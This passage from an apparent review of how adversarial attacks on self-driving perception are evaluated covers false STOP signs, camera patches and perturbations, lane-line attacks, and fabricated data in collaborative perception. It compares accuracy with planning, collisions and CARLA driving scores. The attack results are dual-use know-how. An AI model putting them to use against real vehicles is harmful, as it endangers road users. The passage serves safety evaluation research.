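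The paper's claim about STOP signs at night is weaker because the team did not test a false STOP sign on either production car. The detector reported the false sign in 47.8% of night-time frames, and the team inferred from sign memory that the attack could reach 100% at the system level. The inference follows from the formula, since a constant rate of 47.8% over six memory segments would give a SysAA of 98%, and a single segment with a rate of 100% would give 100%.

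The paper's own simulation shows why researchers need to test whether detecting a sign changes how the car drives. The simulated car never stopped for SIB's false STOP sign, yet SysAA would give that sign a score near 100% if the detector reported it reliably over the last 15 m, because the formula gives a false sign full credit wherever the car detects it.

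## Planning and steering: why lost accuracy and danger come apart

A detection affects the car only through the path and speed that the planner computes from it. Accuracy scores count a misplaced box the same wherever it is, but most boxes are far from the car's path. An attack can therefore greatly lower a detector's score without changing the trajectory. It can also leave the car with no clear path while barely changing the score.

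### From boxes to a path

Many planners search through candidate trajectories. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, used a planner of this type, which works roughly as follows:

1. The planner receives the car's position, speed, heading and steering angle, a goal region, the permitted speeds, and a list of boxes marked as moving or stationary.
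2. It joins short ready-made manoeuvres, such as driving straight or bearing slightly left, into longer trajectories.
3. It discards any trajectory on which the car and a box would occupy the same place at the same time.
4. It returns the trajectory with the lowest cost among the rest. The search method, called A*, first extends the partial trajectory with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal.

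If every candidate runs into a box, the planner returns no trajectory.

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, and its planner keeps at least 0.5 m from every object. A false stationary object 3 m outside the lane does not change the trajectory the planner chooses. A real parked car at the edge of the lane leaves a gap of 0.85 m, so the car can pass. If the detector places the parked car 0.4 m too close to the lane, the gap the planner computes shrinks to 0.45 m, and the car has to swerve or slow down. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the parked car juts 0.5 m into the lane and the detector places it 0.4 m too far out, the planner computes a gap of 0.75 m, but the car passes with an actual gap of 0.35 m.

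Average precision does not distinguish between these cases. Zhang and colleagues count a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box by more than 70%. For a vehicle 1.8 m wide, a sideways shift of 32 cm is enough to fail this test. The shifted box counts as a false alarm and the real vehicle as a miss, whether the vehicle is beside the lane or across a car park.

### Two detectors and two attacks

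Zhang and colleagues tested Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, two networks that estimate three-dimensional boxes from a pair of cameras. The test scenes came from KITTI, a public collection of real road recordings. A single frame does not show which vehicles are moving, so the team trained a separate network to label them, which was 98% accurate on its validation scenes. Another network sorted scenes into streets and highways to select suitable speeds.

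The planner had to reach a region 15 m ahead, in the same lane or in the lane to the left or right. Each setting covered 600 scenes, which the team scored in three ways:

- The success rate is the share of scenes in which the planner finds any trajectory.
- The collision rate is the share of those trajectories that end in a collision.
- The safe driving rate is the share of all scenes with a collision-free trajectory, which equals success rate × (1 − collision rate).

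The perturbation attack changes every pixel of the camera images by a small amount and assumes that the attacker can tap into the car's image stream. The patch attack adds a small pattern that makes the detector report objects that are not there. Zhang and colleagues placed the patch either at random or in the part of the image that matched the intended manoeuvre. The table shows results for keeping the lane, with average precision for the easiest of the benchmark's three difficulty levels:

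| Detector and attack | Average precision | Success rate | Collision rate | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.9% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, weakest perturbation | 22.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| DSGN, patch placed ahead | 65.0% | 96.7% | 0.9% | 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.5% | 96.4% | 1.1% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch at random | 53.2% | 81.2% | 1.4% | 80.1% |
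| Stereo R-CNN, patch placed ahead | 47.8% | 57.5% | 4.7% | 54.7% |

DSGN lost more than two thirds of its precision to the weakest perturbation, but the safe driving rate did not fall. After three rounds of the same perturbation, its precision was almost zero, and the safe driving rate was still 95.8%. Stereo R-CNN lost only three points of precision to a randomly placed patch, but its safe driving rate fell by 15 points.

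Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the false objects appear. The perturbations produced many false objects, but nearly all were beside the road, where no sensible trajectory would go. A patch produced only a few, but these were fairly likely to be on the road ahead. The team suspected that perturbations create false objects more easily in the varied texture of verges and buildings than on smooth asphalt. To test this, they replaced the roadside texture with that of the road surface and reran the attack. The false objects beside the road disappeared for both detectors. The published evidence is a set of example images, not a count over many scenes, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show how often it holds.

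The patch had little effect on DSGN, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to spatial pyramid pooling, which combines image features at several scales. In Stereo R-CNN, the patch's influence spread through successive layers until it covered almost the whole area they examined, while in DSGN it shrank back to the patch's size after the pooling step. They did not test this explanation more directly by removing the step from DSGN and repeating the attack.

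### What the three safety scores measured

The finding that perturbations barely affected safety depends on the score used. Under the strongest perturbation, DSGN's collision rate for a move into the right-hand lane rose from 1.7% to 5.9% (from about 9 to about 30 collisions in 600 scenes). Stereo R-CNN's collision rate rose from 3.3% to 11.3%, and its safe driving rate fell by eight or nine points for all three manoeuvres. These effects are small compared with the loss of precision, but a threefold rise in collisions is not negligible.

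When the patch lay ahead of a car that was keeping its lane, Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate fell by about 41 percentage points, mostly because the planner failed to find a trajectory in many more scenes. It found one in about 345 of 600 scenes instead of 578, while collisions rose only from about 6 to 16. Zhang and colleagues count a failure to plan among the most dangerous outcomes. In a real car, however, the result depends on what the software does when it has no trajectory. A controlled stop would strand the car or surprise the driver behind, which is a different hazard from driving into something.

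The planner also sometimes failed without detection errors. Given the true positions of all objects, it reached the goal safely in 98.0% of scenes when keeping the lane, 89.7% when moving left and 85.2% when moving right. A second search method, greedy best-first search, gave similar results, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the choice of planner did not explain the effects of the attacks. But they compared the planners only on true positions, so one could still be less affected by false boxes.

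With random patch placement, Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate averages 71.6% over the three manoeuvres. A breakdown of random placement gives 74.4% when the patch lay in the direction of travel and 90.1% when it did not. These figures are hard to reconcile, since both rates are above the 71.6% average. The breakdown still supports the main explanation, because patches away from the intended path had no harmful effect.

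The largest limitation is that the planner ran on recorded scenes, so the experiment measured how errors affect a single plan but not what happens as the car follows it. For each scene, the detector processed one moment, the planner computed one trajectory, and the software checked that trajectory for collisions. Covering 15 m took 1 to 2.5 seconds at the assigned speeds, and in that time a real car would process dozens of new frames and revise its plan. A tracker would also remove false objects that appeared only briefly, although a fixed patch might produce the same false object frame after frame.

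Zhang and colleagues did not report a run in which the planner received no boxes. Such a run would show how many scenes required the car to avoid anything. If the road were clear for the next 15 m in most scenes, even a car that detected nothing would score well, and a detector with zero precision would look safe for that reason alone.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

If the planner determines which errors matter, researchers can use a planner to score the detector. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a neural network on human driving. Given a map and the surrounding objects, it predicts the probability that the car will be at each possible position at several future moments.

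The network makes this prediction twice, once with the true objects o* and once with the detector's objects o. The score is the difference between the two predictions, added up over the next T time steps:

PKL = Σ D( p(x at time t+Δ | o*) ‖ p(x at time t+Δ | o) ), for Δ = 1 to T.

Here x is the car's position, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

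D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

If the two distributions are identical, every logarithm is zero, and so is the score. A false box behind a hedge that leaves the prediction unchanged therefore adds nothing to the score, however much it lowers average precision.

A simplified example with one time step and two possible positions shows how the score works. Suppose that on an empty road the network gives a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to braking, and that a false object in the lane reverses these probabilities. The score is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. Now suppose that a pedestrian is in the lane and the correct prediction is 10% driving on and 90% braking. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities are again reversed and the score is also 1.76.

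The metric measures how much the plan changes, so needless braking and a failure to brake get the same score if they change the plan equally. Measuring danger requires another term for the consequences. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner has learned to follow its lane and largely ignore pedestrians, missing a pedestrian will have little effect on the score.

A simpler approach, which needs no trained planner, is to draw a safety-relevant zone around the car and count only the errors inside it. A basic zone can be derived from the braking formula. At 30 mph, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6.0 m/s², a car needs 6.7 m + 15.0 m = 21.7 m to stop. At constant speed, it covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 2.4 m. The zone would therefore extend at least 21.7 m ahead and, at its far end, at least 2.4 m to each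 side of the car's path. It would also need a margin beyond the stopping distance, because the system must detect the pedestrian before the last possible moment.

Such a zone extends the system-critical range from a line to an area. It would exclude most of the roadside boxes that Zhang and colleagues observed. But its edge is arbitrary, since an error just inside counts fully and one just outside is ignored. Unless the evaluator weights them, errors inside the zone also count equally whether or not they lie on the car's path. Planned lane changes and fast cross traffic require zones of other shapes, so a single fixed zone will be too large on some roads and too small on others.

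### Requirements for the car and guarantees for its parts

Safety engineers face the same problem when they have to show that a perception system is good enough. Salay and colleagues, cited by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, made the argument mentioned earlier that a link is missing between requirements and guarantees. The gap is particularly wide for perception, because the performance of machine-learned components is uncertain and varies with conditions. Burton, cited in the same paper, concluded that engineers need probabilistic reasoning and a causal account of how a model's weaknesses lead to system failures, and that no single form of evidence is enough.

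One way to express the missing link is to break down the probability of a collision:

P(collision) = Σ P(situation) · P(error pattern | situation) · P(collision | error pattern, situation).

The sum covers every combination of driving situation and error pattern. An error pattern might be six consecutive misses starting 20 m from a pedestrian, or a false box in the lane for half a second. Average precision provides none of the three factors, because it pools errors from all the situations in a test set and does not measure how often those situations arise in traffic or what the car would do.

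In the stereo results with a randomly placed patch, DSGN lost seven points of average precision, but its safe driving rate in lane keeping did not change. Stereo R-CNN lost only three points of average precision while the same rate fell by 15 points, so no single rule for converting average precision into safety could fit both models.

A useful guarantee for a component has to specify the pattern of errors that the vehicle can't tolerate. The limit of thirteen consecutive misses for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, described earlier, has this form because it follows from the car's braking distance and its tracker. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that two safety standards for autonomous systems, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, similarly stress the need to identify safety-related subsets of the inputs and the types of error that can contribute to failures of the whole system.

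Engineers can estimate the first factor from ordinary traffic and the second from natural errors, but these estimates may not hold under attack, because an attacker can choose the junction and the error. A situation that is rare in ordinary driving may then contribute most of the risk. Estimates of the third factor are easier to reuse for attacks, because the braking distance is the same whether glare or a printed pattern hides the pedestrian.

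### Lane keeping and accumulated errors

Many driver-assistance systems steer by lane lines. A network finds the left and right lines, the software takes the midpoint between them as the desired path, and a controller turns the wheel to follow it. The usual accuracy score comes from a 2017 competition held by the company TuSimple. It is the share of sampled points on a line that the network places within 20 pixels of their true position.

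This score is a poor measure of error in the midpoint. If the network places the left line 30 pixels too far left and the right line 30 pixels too far right, accuracy is zero even though the midpoint is exactly right. Placing both lines 19 pixels too far right gives 100% accuracy but shifts the midpoint by 19 pixels. The same pixel error is a larger physical error farther ahead. Where a 3.6 m lane is 600 pixels wide in the image, 19 pixels correspond to 11 cm, and where it is only 100 pixels wide, to 68 cm.

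Feedback then determines whether the error grows. A heading error of one degree at 65 mph moves the car sideways at about half a metre per second. In a closed loop, the next image shows the car off centre, and a working detector lets the controller steer back. If the attack also affects each new image, the errors accumulate. A test on a fixed recording shows neither the correction nor the accumulation.

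Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared accuracy with driving for four lane detectors of different design. They measured accuracy on TuSimple images and then connected each detector to openpilot's steering software. The simulation started from recordings of highway drives and warped the images to show what the camera would have seen from the car's new position. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds, enough to take it from the centre of a highway lane to the line. The table shows the results for false lines on the road:

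| Lane detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, false line | Attack success in driving | Large deviation without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 90% | 20% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 58% | 30% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 83% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 30% | 5% |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy with and without the false line but was the easiest to steer out of its lane. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate without an attack, was the hardest to steer out. UltraFast had the lowest accuracy under attack and was also the second easiest to steer out, so Sato and Chen overstate the pattern when they describe the driving results as the complete opposite of the accuracy results.

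The detectors' designs may explain part of the result. LaneATT represents lanes as deviations from straight reference lines, which may make it sensitive to a straight false line. PolyLaneNet fits smooth curves and is biased towards straight lanes, which is an advantage on mostly straight highways. The accuracy figures and the driving results also came from different sets of recordings, so the comparison changed the data as well as the metric. LaneATT may have transferred poorly to the second set, where lane lines were less distinct.

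### Lateral deviation and its per-frame substitute

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, removed this mismatch by labelling the lanes in 100 one-second highway clips, which allowed them to measure accuracy and driving on the same recordings. They define end-to-end lateral deviation as the car's largest distance from the lane centre during a closed-loop run:

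E2E-LD = max |L_t − C_t|, for t up to T_E.

L_t is the car's sideways position at time t, C_t is the position of the lane centre at that point, and T_E is the length of the run, here 20 frames (one second).

The calculation needs a new image after every steering command, which makes it too slow to run continually while a network is training. The cheaper substitute, per-frame simulated lateral deviation, uses a single image. The software steers for one step according to the lanes detected in that image. For the remaining steps it follows the true lane centre, so it needs no further images. The score is

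PSLD = (1/T_p) · max |L̃_t − C_t|, for t from 1 to T_p,

where L̃_t is the position in this shortened simulation and T_p is its number of steps. It estimates how far one bad frame would push the car if perception worked perfectly afterwards.

Sato and Chen then attacked each detector with a pattern covering a 36 m stretch of road and calculated how strongly accuracy correlated with lateral deviation across the 100 clips:

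| Lane detector | Accuracy, no attack | Deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Deviation, attack | Correlation, no attack | Correlation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m | −0.65 | −0.13 |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m | −0.58 | −0.24 |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m | −0.60 | −0.27 |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m | −0.57 | 0.08 |

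Without an attack, the car stayed closer to the centre in clips where the detector was more accurate, so the standard score was a reasonable guide to which clips would cause trouble. Sato and Chen interpret the strong negative correlations between accuracy and deviation as a sign that better accuracy may have made driving worse. Their own definition implies the reverse, because a smaller deviation is better.

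Under attack, the correlation between accuracy and deviation almost disappeared. A straight-line relationship with accuracy accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation in deviation without an attack (the square of the correlation), but at most 7% with one. Changing the 20-pixel tolerance did not fix this. Measuring the detected lines' error in metres on the road matched deviation more closely, with an average correlation of 0.29 under attack, but still gave too much weight to distant points, which affect steering less.

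Comparing the detectors also supports a weaker version of the original claim. Without an attack, SCNN was 15 points more accurate than PolyLaneNet, but the car drifted about equally far with either. Under attack, the car drifted least with PolyLaneNet, which had the second-lowest accuracy. However, this ranking depended on training. After the detectors were trained further on similar highway recordings, the car drifted 0.54 m under attack with PolyLaneNet and 0.52 m with SCNN.

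The per-frame substitute correlated with lateral deviation at 0.38 to 0.93 without an attack and at 0.93 to 0.97 with one. Sato and Chen suggest that the match is closer under attack because the car drifts steadily in one direction, whereas it normally weaves around the centre. The test procedure probably contributed too, because they calculated the substitute for later frames under attack from images produced by simulating the attacked drive up to each frame. The car was already off centre in those images, so both scores included the same drift. The high correlations do not show that a single image from an undisturbed drive would predict the outcome equally well.

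### End-to-end models in open and closed loops

The usual open-loop test of an end-to-end model compares the model's planned trajectory with the one a human or expert driver followed in the recording, because the model has no detections or lane points to score. The error is the distance in metres between the positions on the two trajectories at a fixed time ahead.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, measured both this error and closed-loop driving for the same models. They rebuilt 15 real junctions in the CARLA simulator and filled them with traffic from 800 roadside camera clips. They trained five models on half of the clips and tested them on a quarter. No attacks were involved. The table gives the average error one and two seconds ahead, and the success rate for complete drives:

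| Model | Open-loop error | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35.0% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 29.6% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47.0% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10.0% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1.0% |

The open-loop error identified the two weakest models but put the other three in the wrong order. VAD had the smallest error but completed far fewer drives than UniAD. The largest difference between them was at red lights, where UniAD succeeded in every test and VAD in 23%. An average distance error can hide this kind of failure. A car that creeps over a stop line at half a metre a second is 1 m from the correct position after two seconds, which is less than VAD's average error at two seconds.

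AD-MLP's results show how much an open-loop score depends on the recordings. The model plans using only the car's own past motion, with no data about the road. It still scored well in open-loop tests on nuScenes, an older dataset with mostly simple driving, and that result led many researchers to distrust such scores. The same approach's planned positions were off by more than 8 m at the more varied junctions of DriveE2E. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests still have some value if the scenes are difficult enough, but cannot replace closed-loop tests.

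Driving success also depends on how the car uses a model's output. A version of TCP that followed its predicted trajectory succeeded in 25.5% of drives, while one that used its predicted pedal and steering commands succeeded in 3%.

The closed loop in DriveE2E is incomplete, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car drives more slowly than the original driver did, a recorded vehicle may run into it where a real driver would have braked. Closed-loop testing is also slow. Testing UniAD took 103 seconds per scene, or almost six hours for 200 scenes.

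The attacks on end-to-end models by Sahu and colleagues show that lateral deviation can miss danger as well. They drove two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, along a 1,130 m route in CARLA with dense traffic. Besides lane deviation, they recorded a driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives some of Transfuser's results:

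| Disturbance of the camera images | Frames affected | Mean distance from lane centre | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.23 m | 100 |
| Blur | all | 1.47 m | 0.1 |
| Blur | every 4th | 0.13 m | 18 |
| Blur | every 11th | 0.22 m | 36 |
| False objects, weaker setting | every 4th | 0.38 m | 1.1 |

With blur in every fourth frame, the car stayed closer to the lane centre than it had without an attack, but its driving score fell by 82 points because of penalties. A car can hit the vehicle in front or run a red light while centred in its lane. Lateral deviation is a suitable metric for attacks on lane keeping, where leaving the lane is the main hazard, but it does not measure braking.

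Blurring one frame in eleven affects about 9% of the images, roughly two a second. In a modular stack, a tracker that tolerates a few missed detections would normally keep following objects through those frames. Transfuser's low scores suggest that an end-to-end model may not compensate in this way, although the results are too irregular to establish this. For example, Transfuser had a perfect score at the medium and high settings when coloured strips appeared in every fourth frame, but scored 21.6 when the same strips appeared in every eleventh frame.

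Interfuser's results are even less regular. Without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It completed the whole route in 16 of the 18 attacked conditions, with a perfect driving score in three of them. Sahu and colleagues used a single route, published one driving score per condition, and did not report how much that score varies between repeated runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the near-total failures under continuous blur, but it could explain many of the smaller differences. They did not measure open-loop error for either model, so their results cannot show whether it would have predicted the failures.

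## Collisions, near-misses, violations and failed trips: scoring the whole car

After a closed-loop test, researchers have a log of where the car went, how fast it drove and what it hit. They can turn the log into many different scores, and an attack that looks serious by one score may look harmless by another. The table lists the main ones for a test of N runs:

| Score | Calculation | What it misses |
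|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Runs with a collision / N | How hard the car hit, and how close it came in the other runs |
| Impact speed | Speed relative to the object on contact | Every run without contact |
| Violation rate | Runs in which the car breaks the rule / N | Whether anyone was in the way |
| Distance past the stop line | Stopping point minus position of the line | Runs in which the car never stops |
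| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of gap / closing speed during the run | Tailgating at equal speed, where the closing speed is zero |
| Lane departure | Share of runs, or of the driving, outside the lane | Everything that goes wrong inside the lane |
| Route completion | Distance covered / length of the route | How the car drove |
| Delay | Travel time with the attack minus travel time without it | Trips that never finish |

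A collision rate gives a light bump the same weight as a crash at full speed. If a car at speed v starts to brake s metres before an obstacle, and s is too short, it hits the obstacle at

v_impact = √(v² − 2as).

At 30 mph and a deceleration of 6.0 m/s², the car needs 15 m to stop. If an attack delays braking until the car is 10 m from an obstacle, the impact speed is 17 mph. If braking starts at 5 m, the impact speed is 24 mph and the impact energy is twice as high.

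The scores for a STOP sign can also conflict. In their 2022 simulations, Shen and colleagues recorded the stopping rate (the share of runs in which the car stops, even past the line), the violation rate, and the distance past the line. Suppose that in ten runs the car stops before the line six times, stops 1 m past it three times, and drives straight through once. The stopping rate is 90% and the violation rate is 40%. The average distance past the line is 1 m, but this excludes the most dangerous run because the car never stopped.

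Raw counts also depend on how far the car gets. Sahu and colleagues ended a run early if the car was stuck for more than 180 seconds. When they blurred every camera frame, the end-to-end model Transfuser had 11 collisions and Interfuser had two. But Transfuser covered 65% of the 1,130 m route before it got stuck, and Interfuser only 9%, so Transfuser had about 15 collisions per kilometre and Interfuser about 19. Two collisions are too few to rank the models, but it would be wrong to conclude from the raw counts that Interfuser coped far better. Interfuser also spent 45% of its driving outside its lane, compared with 3% for Transfuser.

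### Near-misses when collisions are rare

*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 competition in which teams designed patches to make a simulated car crash into a truck. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time, but the tracker did not lose the truck and the car did not crash. A pass-or-fail test like this is easy to understand, but it scores a patch that delays braking by half a second the same as one that does nothing.

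Near-misses can reveal an attack's effect when collisions are too rare to show it. Suppose an attack raises the chance of a collision from 0% to 5% per run, and the chance of a near-miss from 10% to 50%. In 20 attacked runs, there is a 36% chance of seeing no collisions, but there would be about ten near-misses, compared with about two in 20 benign runs.

To count near-misses, researchers have to choose a threshold, but the same time to collision is more dangerous at higher speeds. A car approaching a stationary object at speed v with a time to collision of τ has vτ metres left and needs v²/2a metres to stop, where a is its braking deceleration, so it can stop in time only if τ is greater than v/2a. At 6.0 m/s², this limit is 0.5 seconds at 22 km/h (14 mph), 1.1 seconds at 30 mph and 2.4 seconds at 65 mph. A time to collision of 1.5 seconds therefore leaves a slow car plenty of room, but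 above 40 mph braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

Runs that end in a collision also have to count as below the threshold. Otherwise, an attack that turns near-misses into crashes would appear to reduce the danger.

Crossing traffic needs a different measure, because two cars on crossing paths may not be approaching each other along a single line. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, define a conflict as two vehicles approaching the same place within a set time of each other. In simulations of Apollo, without attacking its perception, they first searched for situations with many conflicts, then adjusted the other vehicles to turn these conflicts into collisions. On straight roads, this method found up to 12 types of collision, while two methods that searched directly for collisions found 6 and 10. This supports using conflicts as early signs of varied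 crashes, but it does not show how many conflicts correspond to one collision, and that ratio may also change under attack.

### Late and needless braking in collaborative perception

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) measures both near-misses and needless braking under an attack on collaborative perception, in which cars share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. In the attack, one of the cars sends false data that shifts another vehicle's perceived position by up to half a metre per frame.

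The shift is small but consistent, so the tracker follows it instead of smoothing it out. In tests on recorded drives, the shifts added up to about 1.4 m of tracking error, which the prediction module amplified into an error of 3 to 5 m in the vehicle's expected path. But a large prediction error was not always dangerous. In one case the expected path was off by 6.6 m on average, but it curved away from the victim's car and never came within 8 m of it.

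Zhang and colleagues then ran the attack in closed loop in CARLA, on a car with lidar, a tracker, a prediction network and adaptive cruise control. The table shows results at each stage for the perception model used in that car:

| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | The detected box overlaps the attacker's intended box by more than 50% | 75% |
| Recorded drives | The other vehicle's predicted path comes within 3 m of the car | 19% to 50% |
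| Closed loop, vehicle shifted into the lane | The car brakes on a clear road | 9 of 12 |
| Closed loop, obstacle shifted out of the lane | The car brakes late | 4 of 10 |

The range for recorded drives covers different levels of attacker knowledge and two prediction networks.

In the late-braking tests, a stopped vehicle jutted slightly into the lane. In the four successful cases, the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still going 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. It was then about 60 cm from the obstacle and would have needed 3.1 m to stop, even braking at 6.0 m/s². At the same speed, a time to collision just below 1.5 seconds would have left about 9 m, so the four cases may differ greatly in severity.

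Zhang and colleagues show two collisions in an appendix, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h, but do not report a collision rate, so it is unclear whether these were the only ones. In another run, the attack was too weak and the car stopped safely, with a minimum time to collision of 1.86 seconds. This run would be a near-miss under a 2-second threshold, but a 3-second threshold would also include the undisturbed approach, at 2.6 seconds.

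Results for recorded drives are just as sensitive to the choice of the 3 m limit. The smallest predicted distance was typically about 4.6 m without an attack, and the median under attack was 3.7 to 4.4 m. Raising the limit to 4.4 m would classify at least half of the attacked cases as dangerous, even though the attacks reduced the typical distance by less than a metre.

### CARLA's driving score

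The driving score that Sahu and colleagues used comes from the public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each type of infraction has a penalty coefficient that applies every time the infraction occurs. The score for a route is

DS = R × P, where P = p₁^n₁ · p₂^n₂ · …

R is the percentage of the route completed, pⱼ is the coefficient for infraction type j, and nⱼ is how often it occurred. Sahu and colleagues list the coefficients as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a STOP sign. Three simple runs then score as follows:

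| Run | R | P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full route, one STOP-sign violation | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Halt after 60% of the route, no infraction | 60 | 1.0 | 60 |
| Full route, one pedestrian hit | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

The coefficients determine how heavily each kind of harm counts relative to the others. A car that runs two red lights without hitting anything scores 49, slightly less than a car that hits a pedestrian, whatever the speed of the impact.

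A reader therefore cannot tell from the score what happened. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, Transfuser scored 0.26 under strong electromagnetic interference in every frame. It committed no infractions but covered only 0.26% of the route, about 3 m, and blocked the road. Under continuous blur it had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and scored 0.13. Higher scores can also be ambiguous. Transfuser scored 69.9 in a run in which it broke no rules but ran out of time, and Interfuser scored 70 in several runs in which it finished the route but ran a red light.

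Penalties multiply, so a car that keeps breaking rules can score higher by stopping before the end of the route. Suppose it runs one STOP sign per kilometre on a 10 km route. After x kilometres its score is 10x · 0.8^x, which peaks at x = 1/ln(1/0.8), or about 4.5 km. Stopping there gives a score of 16.5, while finishing the route gives 10.7. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes this incentive and tests a revised formula under which models that stop after one kilometre score much lower.

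CARLA found that leaderboard participants were using the same strategy and changed the penalty in version 2.1 (March 2025). It advises against comparing the new scores with those from version 2.0. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the best version 2.0 score was only 6.8 out of 100. It also notes that collisions can lower the score twice, through the penalty and by blocking the car so that it covers less of the route. The three runs above and the results of Sahu and colleagues use the older coefficients.

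CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the overall score as the mean of the route scores, not the product of average completion and average penalty. If a car finishes one route with a penalty of 0.5 and covers half of another without infractions, it scores 50 on each and 50 overall. Multiplying the averages would give about 56.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a normalized driving score on long routes, because the ordinary score can fall as a car completes more of the route, even if its infraction rate stays constant. It also describes the success rate, which is the share of scenarios a car handles correctly, regardless of how badly it fails the others. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports progress, three safety metrics and two distances separately in a closed-loop test of 913 scenes without attacks. Separate scores make it harder to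 rank models, but they let a reader see whether a car avoided collisions only by barely moving.

### Scoring needless stops

An appearing attack may make a car brake for an object that isn't there, yet cause no collision or traffic violation. If the car stops for 20 seconds and then finishes the route, the older driving score is still 100.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a stop. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the car braked needlessly on 9 of 12 roads but never slowed below 6.5 km/h. *Dynamic Deception* counts only complete stops, so under its rule the same attack would have succeeded on none of the 12 roads.

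The attack slowed the car by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s². The 2023 STOP-sign study treated a similar rate, 3.4 m/s², as safe for ordinary driving, so "hard braking" describes the worst runs better than the typical one. The risk to traffic behind depends on the gap. If a driver followed 8 m behind at 22 km/h and did not react during that second, the gap would shrink to about 6.4 m and the time to collision would be about two seconds.

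Researchers could measure this risk by putting a following vehicle with a fixed gap and reaction time into every run. They could report the following vehicle's minimum time to collision, along with the attacked car's peak deceleration, lowest speed, time stopped and delay. They would need to count unfinished trips separately, because those trips have no total travel time from which to calculate a delay.

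Cars can brake needlessly even without an attack, as Interfuser did in its benign run, so a score for needless stops is meaningless without an attack-free baseline.

### Benign runs and the choice of scenarios

The simplest estimate of an attack's effect is the rate with the attack minus the benign rate. If a car overruns the stop line in 60% of attacked runs and 20% of benign runs, the estimated effect is 40 percentage points. The benign rate also needs to come from enough runs. If each percentage comes from ten runs, there are eight violations in total. Even if the attack had no effect, six or more of the eight would occur in the attacked runs by chance about 8% of the time.

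A single benign run is a particularly weak baseline. Subtracting Interfuser's benign score of 74 from its three perfect scores under attack would make those attacks appear to improve its driving by 26 points. Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one steering or pedal command can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves, and that the simulator is partly random.

Researchers also need to choose the scenarios before they see the results. Zhang and colleagues tested needless braking only on roads where the car drove normally without an attack. This sensibly excludes roads where the car would have braked anyway, but it also means the 75% rate applies only to the kind of road they tested. They also used a search that keeps the best of several attack attempts, and the car did not always brake when they reran the attack on roads the search had marked as successful. If an attack works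 in 10% of attempts, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time, so reporting only the best attempt would greatly overstate the success rate of a single one.

### How many runs are enough

If the true rate of collisions or violations is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

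p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without an event | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger n, the limit is roughly 3/n. The zero-violation results for STOP signs come from ten runs per combination of attack and speed, so each is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The tests of production cars had three runs per combination, so the limit there is 63%.

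These limits matter because a printed sign affects every car that passes it. If 1,000 self-driving cars a day passed an altered sign that caused violations in 1% of approaches, about ten cars a day would commit a violation. A ten-run experiment would still have about a 90% chance of showing no violations.

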